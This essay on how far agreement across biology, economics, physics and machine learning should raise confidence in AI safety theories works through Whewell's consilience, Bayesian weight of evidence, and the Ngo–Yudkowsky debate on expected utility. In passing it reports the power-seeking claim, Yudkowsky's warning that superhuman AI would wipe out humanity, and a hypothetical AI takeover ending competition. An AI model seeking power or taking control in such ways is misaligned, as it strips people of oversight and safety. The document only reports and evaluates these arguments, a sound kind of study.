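# When Agreement Across Unrelated Fields Should Raise Confidence in an AI Safety Theory

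## What it means for distant fields to agree on a theory

A safety theory is a general claim about how AI systems behave or develop, which people use to judge how dangerous or controllable those systems are. Many of these theories concern machines that nobody has built yet, so direct tests are scarce and defenders often look for support in other fields. Natural selection shapes organisms, competition shapes firms, and training shapes neural networks by adjusting, step by step, the many numbers that these programs' behaviour depends on. Defenders argue that if organisms, firms, neural networks and brains all show the same pattern, then the pattern is probably general and future AI systems will probably show it too.

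John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), has made a careful version of this argument. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed looking for mathematical results about the kind of agent that a selection process tends to produce, and counted natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability as such processes. Wentworth thought the theorems already available pointed in a similar direction, "suggesting deep unifying principles exist". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth added that biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information and making decisions, and that people talk about markets and neural networks in much the same way. Wentworth also observed that organisms are strikingly modular, meaning that they consist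 of parts whose components interact mostly with each other, and that neural networks seem to be modular too. Wentworth treats all this as a reason to look for theorems, and concedes that the usual measure of modularity in networks is "sort of a hacky notion".

Economists have also begun to borrow from biology. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites a model by Ely and Szentes that treats AI as self-propagating software under natural selection. It also cites a model by Chassang on whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents.

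Four claims with this kind of cross-field appeal are important in debates about AI safety. Scaling laws relate a model's error to its size, data or computation, usually by a simple formula. The universality hypothesis holds that different learning systems come to use similar internal features or concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will find them. The power-seeking claim is roughly that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) presents the claim this way before criticising the arguments for it.

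### Whewell and the inverse-square law

The Cambridge polymath William Whewell used the word "consilience", a "jumping together" of separate lines of reasoning, for the special kind of evidence that comes from agreement between distant subjects. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1840), Whewell valued a theory's success in predicting new facts of the same kind as the facts behind it, but thought the evidence was much stronger when a theory framed to explain one class of facts turned out to explain a different class as well. Whewell knew that the first kind of success was not enough, because ancient astronomers had predicted eclipses correctly with a false theory in which the planets moved on circles upon circles around the earth.

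The main example was Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had found, in his third law, that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. If the orbits are simplified to circles, this implies an inverse-square force. A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Since T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², so doubling the distance reduces the pull to a quarter.

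The inverse-square law explains Kepler's third law, the fact from which the reasoning started. It also accounts for his other two laws, that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Nobody had seen a connection between the three before. The match with the equal-areas law is weaker evidence than Whewell suggests, because any force that points at the sun produces equal areas, however its strength varies with distance. The ellipse does test the inverse square. In *The Inductive Epoch of Newton*, Whewell distinguishes the claim that the force follows this law from one planet to the next from the claim that it does so for a single planet at different points of its orbit. The third law bears on the first claim and the ellipse on the second.

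Newton then asked whether the earth's gravity, if it weakened in the same way, would be just strong enough at the moon's distance to hold the moon in its path. Whewell describes this as a calculation of "extreme interest". In modern figures, the moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the ground is, so gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker. A dropped stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the predicted acceleration at the moon's distance is 0.0027 metres per second squared. The formula for circular motion gives the same figure from the moon's distance and its 27.3-day orbit, without using any measurement of a falling stone.

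According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Newton found that one cause explained the motions of Jupiter's moons, the planets, falling bodies and the tides. Whewell was especially struck that the force astronomers had inferred from small disturbances of the moon and planets also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the earth's axis.

Whewell was impressed that the agreement was "unforeseen and uncontemplated". He observed that one can always construct a hypothesis, perhaps several, to represent a single class of facts, and then adjust it as new facts come in. Chemists did this with phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. It accounted for combustion, but once chemists began to weigh things carefully, they could save it only by supposing that it made bodies lighter. Newton's law explained the tides with no such addition.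 The requirement that agreement be unforeseen is hard for safety theories to meet, because an author who already knows the biology, the economics and the machine learning can shape the theory to suit all three.

### From a guarantee of truth to evidence

Whewell thought consilience established that a theory was true. He wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", and he knew of no theory with this property that had turned out false. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, suspects that this confidence rested on Whewell's belief that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the germs of those ideas in human minds. On that view, a mistaken idea would be unlikely to fit several unrelated classes of facts. Without that belief, it is unclear why a false theory could not fit them too.

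John Stuart Mill argued that however many facts a hypothesis explains, another hypothesis may explain them equally well. Whewell had compared a successful prediction to working out the key to an inscription from its visible letters and then correctly guessing the covered ones. Mill replied that a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters can be expected to fit the few that remain, for instance if the writer designed the inscription to have two meanings. As Coko explains, Mill held that the same is true of facts of a new kind. Whether a finding was surprising doesn't affect whether a rival theory could also explain it.

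Mill was right about the guarantee, since Whewell's own two best cases, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light as the nineteenth century understood it, are not strictly true. The definition is also awkward, because nobody in the debate stated what makes two classes of facts different. Coko cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, who noticed the irony that a theory's success in this way shows the classes were alike after all. For example, planets and falling stones are now grouped together as gravitational phenomena. So how surprising an agreement looks depends partly on how people sorted their knowledge at the time.

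Philosophers today mostly defend a weaker claim, that consilience is evidence. Niiniluoto (2016), in *Unification and Confirmation*, calls Whewell's certainty "clearly exaggerated" and argues instead that a theory becomes more probable when it explains what people observe. The underlying rule is that a finding supports a theory if the finding is more probable when the theory is true than when the theory is false. Mill's objection still applies, because the theory could be false in many ways, including any rival being true. If a rival makes the findings just as probable, they cannot help anyone choose between that rival and the theory, though they can still favour both over the many theories that fit badly.

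### Explanation, repeated measurement and analogy

Several fields can agree on a theory in different ways, and only some of these are consilience. In Newton's case, a single theory whose content was already fixed had consequences for orbits, falling bodies and tides, and observers could check each one.

Measuring the same quantity in different ways is not the same as agreeing on a theory. The physicist Thomas Young calculated the length of a wave of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and got nearly the same figure from the colours of thin films. The match most directly supports the claim that the length is real and the value about right, though Whewell understandably listed it as consilience, since the wave theory is needed to turn fringes and colours into a length. The best-known case of this kind is Jean Perrin's set of measurements of Avogadro's number, the count of molecules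 in a standard amount of a substance. In AI research, several tests that find the same tendency in one model likewise give confidence that the tendency exists, but they may not show what explains it.

Analogy is weaker than either, because two fields can share a pattern, even an exact mathematical one, without sharing a cause. Mill's example was the inverse-square law, which holds for the brightness of a lamp as well as for gravity. Light dims with distance because it spreads over a larger and larger sphere, and nobody infers from the shared formula that lamps and planets work by the same mechanism.

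People who are fond of the unity of knowledge sometimes mistake doubt about an analogy between fields for doubt that the fields study the same world. In the discussion under *Panology* (2024), a forum post about a would-be study of "literally everything", one commenter complained of being told they didn't believe in one world when they had only rejected someone's analogies. The commenter invented a character who claims that evolutionary biology proves capitalism correct, because competition produces fitness among firms as it does among organisms. When a second character doubts that the inference carries over, the first asks whether she denies that biology and economics study the same world. Another participant replied that the first character was abusing the assumption of unity by invoking it without any other assumptions.

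That diagnosis seems right. If there is one world, true theories in biology and economics cannot contradict each other. It does not follow that firms are like organisms in any particular respect. To get that far, someone would have to say what plays the part of inheritance in a firm, and how faithfully firms copy whatever it is. (Even then, "fit" would not mean "correct".)

Wentworth's work on markets is a good example of testing an analogy against facts. Economists hypothesise that nobody can reliably extract money from an efficient financial market. Mathematical results called coherence theorems appear to show that if nobody can reliably extract money from a trader, that trader acts as an expected utility maximiser, meaning it behaves as though it scored every outcome on one scale and chose the best average score. Together, these imply that a market has such a scale. But in his AXRP interview,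 Wentworth explains that an economic result on the "non-existence of a representative agent" shows that even ideal markets need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. Whether they will then swap the shares one for one or two for one can depend on which trades got them there, because different trades enrich different people, some of whom prefer Apple.

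So one field conflicted with the theory. Wentworth responded by revising the theorems, which had relied on the unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on history. This was sensible research, but because Wentworth revised the theory to fit the markets, their agreement with the new version can no longer count as surprising evidence for it.

### Odds and the weight of evidence

Some arithmetic helps show how much a given agreement should raise confidence. Niiniluoto mentions fever as evidence of infection, and invented numbers can show how the reasoning works.

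Suppose 10 of the 100 children who visit a clinic one week have a certain infection. The prior odds, the odds before looking at the evidence, are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Fever occurs in 80% of the infected children and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For fever, it is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 9. Counting the children gives the same result, since 8 infected children and 9 others have a fever. A feverish child therefore has a 47% chance of being infected, up from 10%.

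A child with a fever may also have a sore throat, which occurs in 60% of the infected children and 20% of the rest, a ratio of 3. If fever and sore throat are independent within each group, the ratios for the two symptoms multiply, so the odds of infection for a child with both become 24 to 9, and the probability rises to 73%.

The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called the weight of evidence, because adding is often more convenient than multiplying. In logarithms to base 10, the fever weighs 0.90 and the sore throat 0.48, for a total of 1.38. A finding that is equally probable either way, such as brown hair, has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, so even a hundred such findings add nothing. A second thermometer reading on the same child adds hardly anything, because anyone who has seen the first can guess it.

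The starting probability matters too, because a theory that was very unlikely can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it. If only one child in a thousand had the infection, the same fever and sore throat would raise the probability of infection to only about 2%.

No clinic keeps records from which to read off such percentages for a safety theory. People have to judge them, and most of the judging comes down to four questions:

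1. What could biologists, economists or neuroscientists have found that would have counted against the theory?
2. How much does agreement among several fields add to what each contributes alone? Formal accounts of unification try to put a number on this.
3. Are the fields independent, or have they taken ideas, data or methods from one another?
4. How easily could somebody have built a false theory that fitted all of them?

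## Stating the theory so that a field could contradict it

To judge how probable a finding is if a theory is true, someone first has to write down, for each field, what the theory implies researchers should find and what they should not find. People often leave out what researchers should not find. For example, a biologist can't check the claim that "organisms, firms and neural networks all pursue goals" until someone explains what a bacterium's goal is, how to measure it, and how a bacterium without one would behave.

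Key terms often change meaning between fields. An economist may use "value" to mean what someone would give up to get a thing, a biologist to mean the thing's contribution to growth, and a machine-learning researcher to mean a network's estimate of future reward. If the meaning shifts, each field may confirm a different version of the theory, leaving no single theory that they all support. The remedy is to define the term for each field before looking at the findings.

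Even with steady definitions, a theory is no use if its defenders can explain away every failure. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler, in Vienna in 1919, about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

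Popper then compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. In Sigmund Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. In Adler's terms, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Admirers of these theories were impressed that they always fitted, but Popper decided that this was their weakness. If Adler's theory makes neither act more probable than it would be anyway, even a thousand such cases don't support it.

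Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the predicted bending of starlight as 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Popper notes that older physics could yield about half of that if light consisted of projectiles. If astronomers had found no shift, or only half the predicted one, the result would have counted against Einstein's theory.

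### Ngo and Yudkowsky on expected utility

Two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about this kind of test in a text conversation in 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is known for warning that AI much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity. His case draws on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs how good each outcome is by how likely it is. He believes that anything good at steering towards particular outcomes must roughly do this, whether or not it thinks in those terms, and that a sufficiently capable AI therefore will too.

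In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky complains that most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have never used a generalisation that reliably covers new and unobvious cases. He says they know only the imitation, in which somebody is "blathering in a non-expectation-constraining way" about how capitalism is to blame for everything wrong with the world. Such a person can extend the claim to any number of cases because it never leads anyone to expect one thing rather than another. Yudkowsky thought that listeners mistook his own theory for this kind of claim.

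Ngo replied that the supposed order should be judged by its predictive power, and asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky considered the Apollo space programme much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions.

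Yudkowsky answered that advance predictions from expected utility theory are rare, because people had already made shallow versions of everything it deeply predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Organisms could have wanted to roll down hills instead, and Yudkowsky argued that people who dismiss the implication as common sense and demand an advance prediction overlook how strongly the obvious facts already favour an evolutionary explanation. Expected utility theory similarly implies that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. For example, if a regulation blocks one way of making money, someone who wants money will look for another.

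Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible futures, and will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo pointed out that this was still not a successful prediction. When Yudkowsky said the theory makes the same kind of claim about things people can't check yet as about things they can, Ngo answered, "But that's very easy to do! Any theory can do that."

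Ngo worried mainly that when people see a theory fit the known data beautifully, they greatly overestimate how much the data supports it. He thought falsifiable predictions were nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky responded that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that someone who refuses to reason from known facts about them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He added that a person lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north without waiting for an experimentally supported theory of forests. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

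Yudkowsky was right that an old fact can be good evidence, and his hill-rolling example is a proper excluded finding. But the facts he chose do little to favour expected utility theory over its rivals, because almost any theory of the mind implies that people want some things more than others. They also don't help with the harder question of whether a trained network will have one stable set of wants.

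One reader of the transcript argued that the capitalism comparison was easy to dismiss, because the idea that advanced AI is the next step in capitalism has clear counterexamples. For instance, an AI might take over and end all competition. Ngo doubted that this would trouble a believer, who could reply, as Marx did, that capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction. The believer could treat an AI killing everyone as one more example of capitalism becoming more destructive. Ngo wanted predictions to help tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor, and gave the example of applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows and markets can be turbulent.

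### A prediction about bacteria

In the same discussion, John Wentworth offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted, and said he had seen no data on whether it held. Bacteria can often convert one substance into another and back again, because their food supply changes. If the round trip burns energy, one would expect a cell not to run both conversions at once. Wentworth generalised this to predict that, at any given time, one should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell, including the energy carrier ATP, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

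When the gut bacterium E. coli breaks down sugar, it turns fructose-6-phosphate into fructose-1,6-bisphosphate and spends one ATP. When it makes sugar, another enzyme reverses the conversion without recovering the ATP. Let F be the value of fructose-6-phosphate to the cell, B the value of fructose-1,6-bisphosphate, and E the value of the energy in one ATP. Wentworth's rule permits the forward reaction only if F + E ≤ B, and the reverse reaction only if B ≤ F. Both conditions can hold only if E is zero or less, which would mean that energy is worthless to the cell. So the cell should not run both reactions at the same time.

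The rule is more useful for longer loops, in which no single step undoes another. The soil bacterium Bacillus subtilis can turn pyruvate into oxaloacetate, oxaloacetate into phosphoenolpyruvate (PEP), and PEP back into pyruvate. The first two steps use one ATP each, and the last recovers one. Suppose an ATP is worth 1 and pyruvate is worth 2. Then oxaloacetate must be worth at least 3 and PEP at least 4. But the last step turns PEP into one pyruvate and one ATP, worth a total of only 3, so the cell should suppress at least one of the steps. Other values would not help, because every trip round the loop loses one ATP.

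The prediction is weaker than it looks because anyone can choose the values after seeing what the cell does. Some set of values will fit the active reactions as long as those reactions never add up to pure waste. Wentworth acknowledged that his predictions amount to saying that organisms don't waste resources.

Biologists can also reach this conclusion without a theory of agents. *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks* (Liebermeister, 2014) starts from the costs and benefits of making enzymes. If enzyme levels are optimal, reactions must lead from lower to higher "economic potential", and there can be no futile cycles (loops that waste energy). A companion paper, *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes* (2014), adds that cells are likely to regulate the enzymes that could take part in such a loop. So if the prediction succeeds, it supports expected utility theory no more than it supports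 the view that natural selection removes waste.

Bacteria appear to obey the rule in some cases and break it in others. A 2020 study, *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, describes cells as regulating the fructose loop tightly and keeping it minimal, whether they are breaking down sugar or making it. It also cites a measurement of another loop, which turns oxaloacetate back into PEP. That loop used 8.2% of the cell's ATP when the population was growing very slowly, doubling about every 69 hours. Researchers had found this before Wentworth wrote, but his was still an advance prediction because he did not know the answer.

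Wentworth had said that if the prediction failed, biologists would most likely discover that the organism was spending the resources on something useful that they hadn't yet understood. Another participant objected that the theory then seemed able to survive a false prediction, and asked which part of it could ever prove it wrong. Wentworth answered that this explanation was itself a prediction. If biologists investigate the anomaly and find nothing new going on, he said, "that's a very big strike against expected utility theory". Physicists would likewise look first for a hidden source of energy in an engine that seemed more efficient than thermodynamics allows, though enough such engines would change their minds.

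This is a fair answer, provided that the search for a hidden function can fail. Some futile cycles seem to have such a function. *Controlled burn*, a 2025 review, describes their "increasingly recognized signaling properties". Wentworth had allowed for exceptions where cells burn energy to send signals or respond quickly, but he expected these to be mostly unimportant in metabolism. To use this defence for the loop that took 8.2% of the ATP, someone would have to name the benefit, remove the loop, and check whether the cells do worse without it in the conditions where they normally live. Without such a test, "there must be some benefit" could explain any wasteful loop, just as Adler's inferiority feelings could explain any behaviour.

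Biologists have run roughly this kind of experiment on the three-step loop in Bacillus subtilis. They had long supposed that the cell restrains the enzyme for the last step, pyruvate kinase, to avoid wasting energy while it makes sugar. *Allosteric regulation of pyruvate kinase enables efficient and robust gluconeogenesis* tested this in a mutant that had a badly regulated version of the enzyme and trouble growing and using carbon. Breaking the loop, by deleting the gene for the enzyme that turns pyruvate into oxaloacetate, improved none of the mutant's defects, so the wasteful loop was not causing them. A cell can therefore restrain a reaction, as Wentworth's rule requires, and gain something other than the energy saved.

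Everything so far concerns only utility, because none of it involves uncertainty. Wentworth sketched a further prediction about stored resources such as fat. A store's value should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might encounter. The weights act as probabilities and should be the same for every store. Suppose fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, and the cell treats it as worth 4. That implies a weight of one quarter on famine. A second store, worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, should then be worth 3. If the cell treats it as worth 5, the implied weight on famine is three quarters, which is inconsistent with the weight implied by fat. This would be a better test of Yudkowsky's theory, because a cell could avoid every wasteful loop and still fail it.

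### Whether a derivation can replace a track record

A participant who writes as dxu thought Ngo's demand missed the point. Some theories follow from more basic truths, and anyone who understands the connection can no longer coherently imagine a world like ours in which the theory is false. For example, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time. To cast doubt on the conservation of energy, dxu argued, a critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws do change over time. Complaining that the theory had made few advance predictions would not be enough. Likewise, someone who doubts that a theory about evolution carries over to AI should identify a specific difference and show why it matters.

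Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If people had to accept every supposedly deep theory until they found the flaw, they would also have to accept those linking AI to capitalism or symbolic logic.

A derivation supports its conclusion only as well as its premises are supported. Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from symmetries, but whether the laws of physics have those symmetries is an empirical question, which physicists have tested very thoroughly. The theorems behind expected utility also have premises, and markets violate one of them because their preferences can depend on history. So the findings that a theory of this kind rules out should include violations of its premises. An AI researcher would want to know whether trained networks have stable preferences, which the mathematics can't settle.

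Yudkowsky said in the discussion that probability theory and Newton's gravitation are different kinds of idea, and that it makes little sense to ask whether probability theory has predicted anything like the planet Neptune. He said the better question is how anyone knows that some real thing comes close to the abstraction. That seems right, and it gives researchers in each field something definite to measure.

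### When advance prediction counts for more

Most people find a theory more convincing when it predicted a finding than when it was proposed afterward. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", and a theory and a finding do have the same logical relation whichever came first. But an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why timing can matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no evident pattern, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another names all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, but the second person is far more believable about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person almost certainly has some method that works.

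On this account, an advance prediction is a sign of some other merit in a theory or its author. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that this merit is the absence of overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and someone who adjusts a theory to match every measurement will match the errors too, which makes the theory worse at predicting new measurements.

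The statistician Hirotugu Akaike's formula estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of that type assigns to the data, and subtracts k, the number of adjustable quantities. Suppose a straight line, with two adjustable quantities, has a log-probability of −20, and a wavy curve, with nine, has one of −15. The wavy curve fits better, but it scores −24 against the line's −22, so the line should predict better.

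Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If a critic can inspect both theories and calculate scores for them that account for overfitting, knowing how the scientists worked gives the critic no further evidence. But if the critic can't see the theories or doesn't know how they came about, Penny's successful predictions are a reason to think she did not overfit.

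Ngo, as the critic, said he was asking what outsiders should believe when they lack the time to absorb and evaluate Yudkowsky's intuitions. Most people who have to judge a safety theory are such outsiders, particularly if its central idea has no precise definition. The case for demanding advance predictions weakens as the theory becomes more explicit.

Accommodation can also be good evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that someone who averages a class's test scores gets a hypothesis about the average that is bound to fit the scores, yet could hardly be wrong. A known fact can also strongly support a theory if nobody needed it to build the theory. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's theory explained it, but Einstein is usually thought not to have used it to construct the theory.

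The philosopher John Worrall asks whether a finding was needed to fill in a free parameter, a quantity that the theory leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light forms after passing through two slits. They can't then count those bands as evidence that light is a wave, but they can count a later success that uses the same wavelength in another experiment. Safety theories often leave open what counts as an agent or a goal. If an author settled that by looking at bacteria, support for the theory has to come from something other than bacteria. Each such choice also makes a false fit more likely.

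Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation even has an advantage of its own. A scientist who already has a theory may be tempted to invent or alter data to suit it, whereas someone who builds a theory around existing data has no such motive. This advantage matters only to people who can't rule out fraud, and prediction may still be better in other respects.

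### How far a concept can stretch

Requiring fixed definitions seems to rule out extending a concept to new cases, which successful theories do. Before Newton, gravity was the heaviness of things near the ground, and Newton extended the concept to the moon and planets. In *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985), the philosopher Menachem Fisch treats this as a strength. He says that when a theory unites separate laws, either the concepts of one law change to suit the theory, or the theory's own concepts undergo "stretching" to cover the new material. Fisch calls only the second genuine consilience, and holds that it gives the theory extraordinarily high support.

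A stretched concept can still be tested if it still rules something out. When Newton extended gravity to the moon, he kept the inverse-square law, so the moon's known motion could have refuted the extended concept at once. "Capitalism" is easy to stretch too far, and a believer who counts the end of competition as a form of capitalism has given up the one thing that capitalism seemed to require.

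Wentworth's use of "value" lies somewhere between these. A bacterium doesn't want anything, so the word means something quite different here than it does for traders. But the rule against wasteful loops still applies, and biologists can use it to work out which combinations of reactions to look for. Ngo was more doubtful about cultural evolution. He agreed that it is real and important, but thought calling it "evolution" was closer to a metaphor, and he would not expect the comparison to hold in very new circumstances, such as a world where AI systems shape culture.

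### Expected utility theory, field by field

The table below sets out Yudkowsky's theory in this way, using predictions that he and Wentworth made. The theory is that anything under strong enough pressure to achieve results will come to act, at least roughly, as though it weighed outcomes by value and probability. The results so far are mixed for bacteria and unfavourable for markets. The prediction about human behaviour is probably true, but it is so widely shared that it barely supports the theory. Researchers can now look for the pattern in trained networks, because some of these networks solve many novel problems.

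| Field | What "value" means there | What researchers should find | What they should not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial metabolism | What a substance is worth to the cell at that moment, counted in ATP | Active reactions never add up to a loop that only burns energy | A lasting energy-burning loop whose removal harms the cell in no way under natural conditions |
| Bacterial storage | What a stored substance is worth, averaged over possible future environments | One set of weights on future environments accounts for the value of every store | Two stores that imply different chances of famine |
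| Human behaviour | How strongly a person wants something | People who lose one way of making money look for another | People who still want money but ignore other easy ways to make it |
| Financial markets | How many shares of one company the traders together will swap for a share of another | The rate depends only on what the traders hold in total | Equal total holdings with different rates, depending on earlier trades |
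| Trained neural networks | The weight that an outcome carries when the network divides limited resources between plans | Roughly one set of values and probabilities accounts for its choices across many new problems | A highly capable network whose choices fit no such set, even roughly |

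## Calculating how much joint agreement adds

Once researchers know what a theory implies in each field, they can estimate a likelihood ratio for each finding. Multiplying these ratios gives the joint support only if the findings are independent, as fever and sore throat were in the clinic. But findings from several fields may be linked, so that one helps predict another. Wayne Myrvold's *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) gives a formula that covers both cases.

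### Myrvold's coins and the formula

Two records of ten coin tosses might both read HHHTTHTHHT. Both may describe the same ten tosses of one fair coin, or each may describe ten tosses of a different fair coin.

Neither record favours either hypothesis by itself, because on both hypotheses each record comes from a fair coin, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten. But the two records together strongly favour a single coin. If there was one coin, the probability of getting both records is 1 in 1,024, because the second must match the first. If there were two, it is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, or about one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024, and someone who initially thought the hypotheses equally probable should be 99.9% sure that there was one coin.

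To separate the effect of the match from the effect of each record, Myrvold uses a quantity called mutual information. For two findings A and B, it is

I(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ].

This is zero if A and B are independent, positive if learning one makes the other more probable, and negative if it makes the other less probable. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information of the two records is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, if there was one coin, and zero if there were two.

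For a larger set of findings, one adds the information that A gives about B, the information that A and B together give about C, and so on. The total is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of all the findings together to the product of their separate probabilities. The order of the findings doesn't affect the total.

The formula for the weight of evidence takes only a few steps:

1. Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) × 2^I(A, B).
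2. This holds if we assume that the theory is true, and it also holds if we assume that it is false. Write I(true) and I(false) for the mutual information in the two cases.
3. Dividing the equation for "true" by the equation for "false" gives the joint likelihood ratio. It equals the ratio for A, times the ratio for B, times 2^(I(true) − I(false)).
4. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

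total weight = weight of A + weight of B + [ I(true) − I(false) ].

Each additional finding adds its own weight, but there is still only one term in brackets. In the clinic, fever weighs 3 bits and sore throat about 1.6, and the bracket is zero, so the weights add. For the coins, if the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, each record has zero weight and all 10 bits come from the bracket. The bracket can also be negative, which happens when the findings would go together more closely if the theory were false than if it were true, for instance because the fields had copied from one another.

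Myrvold had already published this result in 2003, and notes that John Maynard Keynes had essentially the same formula in 1921. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it doesn't justify any confidence in unifying theories beyond what those rules already give. A footnote to *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* illustrates this with a preacher who urges a man to put more trust in hypotheses that unify the evidence, then explains that he should trust them exactly as much as he would anyway.

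How much of the weight appears in the bracket depends on how one divides up the evidence. If the two coin records are treated as a single finding, there is one weight of 10 bits and no bracket. In *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*, Patrick objects to the leading accounts of unification on the ground that a theory should unify logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well. This objection is a problem for anyone who treats unity as a separate merit that comes in degrees, but it doesn't affect the total, which is 10 bits either way.

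### Definite predictions and shared numbers

Agreement among fields can support a theory in two ways. The theory may make a definite prediction in each field, so that each success is some evidence by itself. Or it may leave a number unspecified but imply that the number is the same in every field, in which case a match across fields is evidence even if no single result is.

Newton's law of gravitation can illustrate the shared number. Myrvold considers someone who believes that a single force centred on the sun acts on all the planets, and that it varies as some power of the distance, r^λ, but who doesn't know the exponent λ. Kepler's third law implies that λ is −2. A separate observation is that the planets' orbits hardly rotate, so the point where a planet is farthest from the sun stays in nearly the same place. Newton worked out that in a nearly circular orbit this point moves forward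 on each revolution by

360 × (1/√(λ + 3) − 1) degrees.

If a planet's orbit doesn't rotate, the exponent λ in the force law must again be −2. An exponent of −2.1 would rotate it by about 19 degrees each time the planet went around, which astronomers would almost certainly have noticed. If there is a single force law, we can therefore use either fact to predict the other, whereas if each planet had its own force law, we would have much less reason to expect the two facts to fit together. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number are strong evidence for the same reason.

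An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a theory implies that a certain number is the same in biology, economics, physics, neuroscience and machine learning, but leaves open what the number is. Each field has ten possible values, all equally probable beforehand. The biologists measure theirs first. The theory allows any of the ten values, so their result adds no support. If the theory is true, the other four fields are then certain to match it. If the theory is false and the fields are unrelated, the chance that all four match is 1 in 10,000, so finding that they do gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in the theory's favor.

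If the theory had specified the value in advance, all five fields would count and the ratio would be 100,000. But before anyone measures anything, a theory that specifies one value out of ten should be ten times less probable than the theory that leaves the value open, so the final odds are the same. The successes also count in the other part of Myrvold's formula, because once a theory implies each finding outright, learning one of them no longer helps to predict the next.

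Now suppose the author can choose a new value for each field after seeing the result. This version also fits all five fields, but it would have fitted any other five results just as well. Each finding has a probability of 1 in 10 whether the theory is true or false, so the separate weights and the bracket are all zero, and the five findings together do not raise confidence in the theory.

Few people would make this mistake with numbers, but it is easy to make with words such as "goal" or "value". If the author could adjust the word's meaning until each field fitted, the agreement is no stronger evidence than that of the five freely chosen numbers.

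### Whether a common explanation adds support of its own

If one coin produced both records, each record is informative about the other, and they have a common origin. Myrvold calls it "mutual information unification" when a theory makes findings informative about each other, and "common origin unification" when it traces them to one cause or explanation. The two often occur together, and many people feel that the common origin is what matters.

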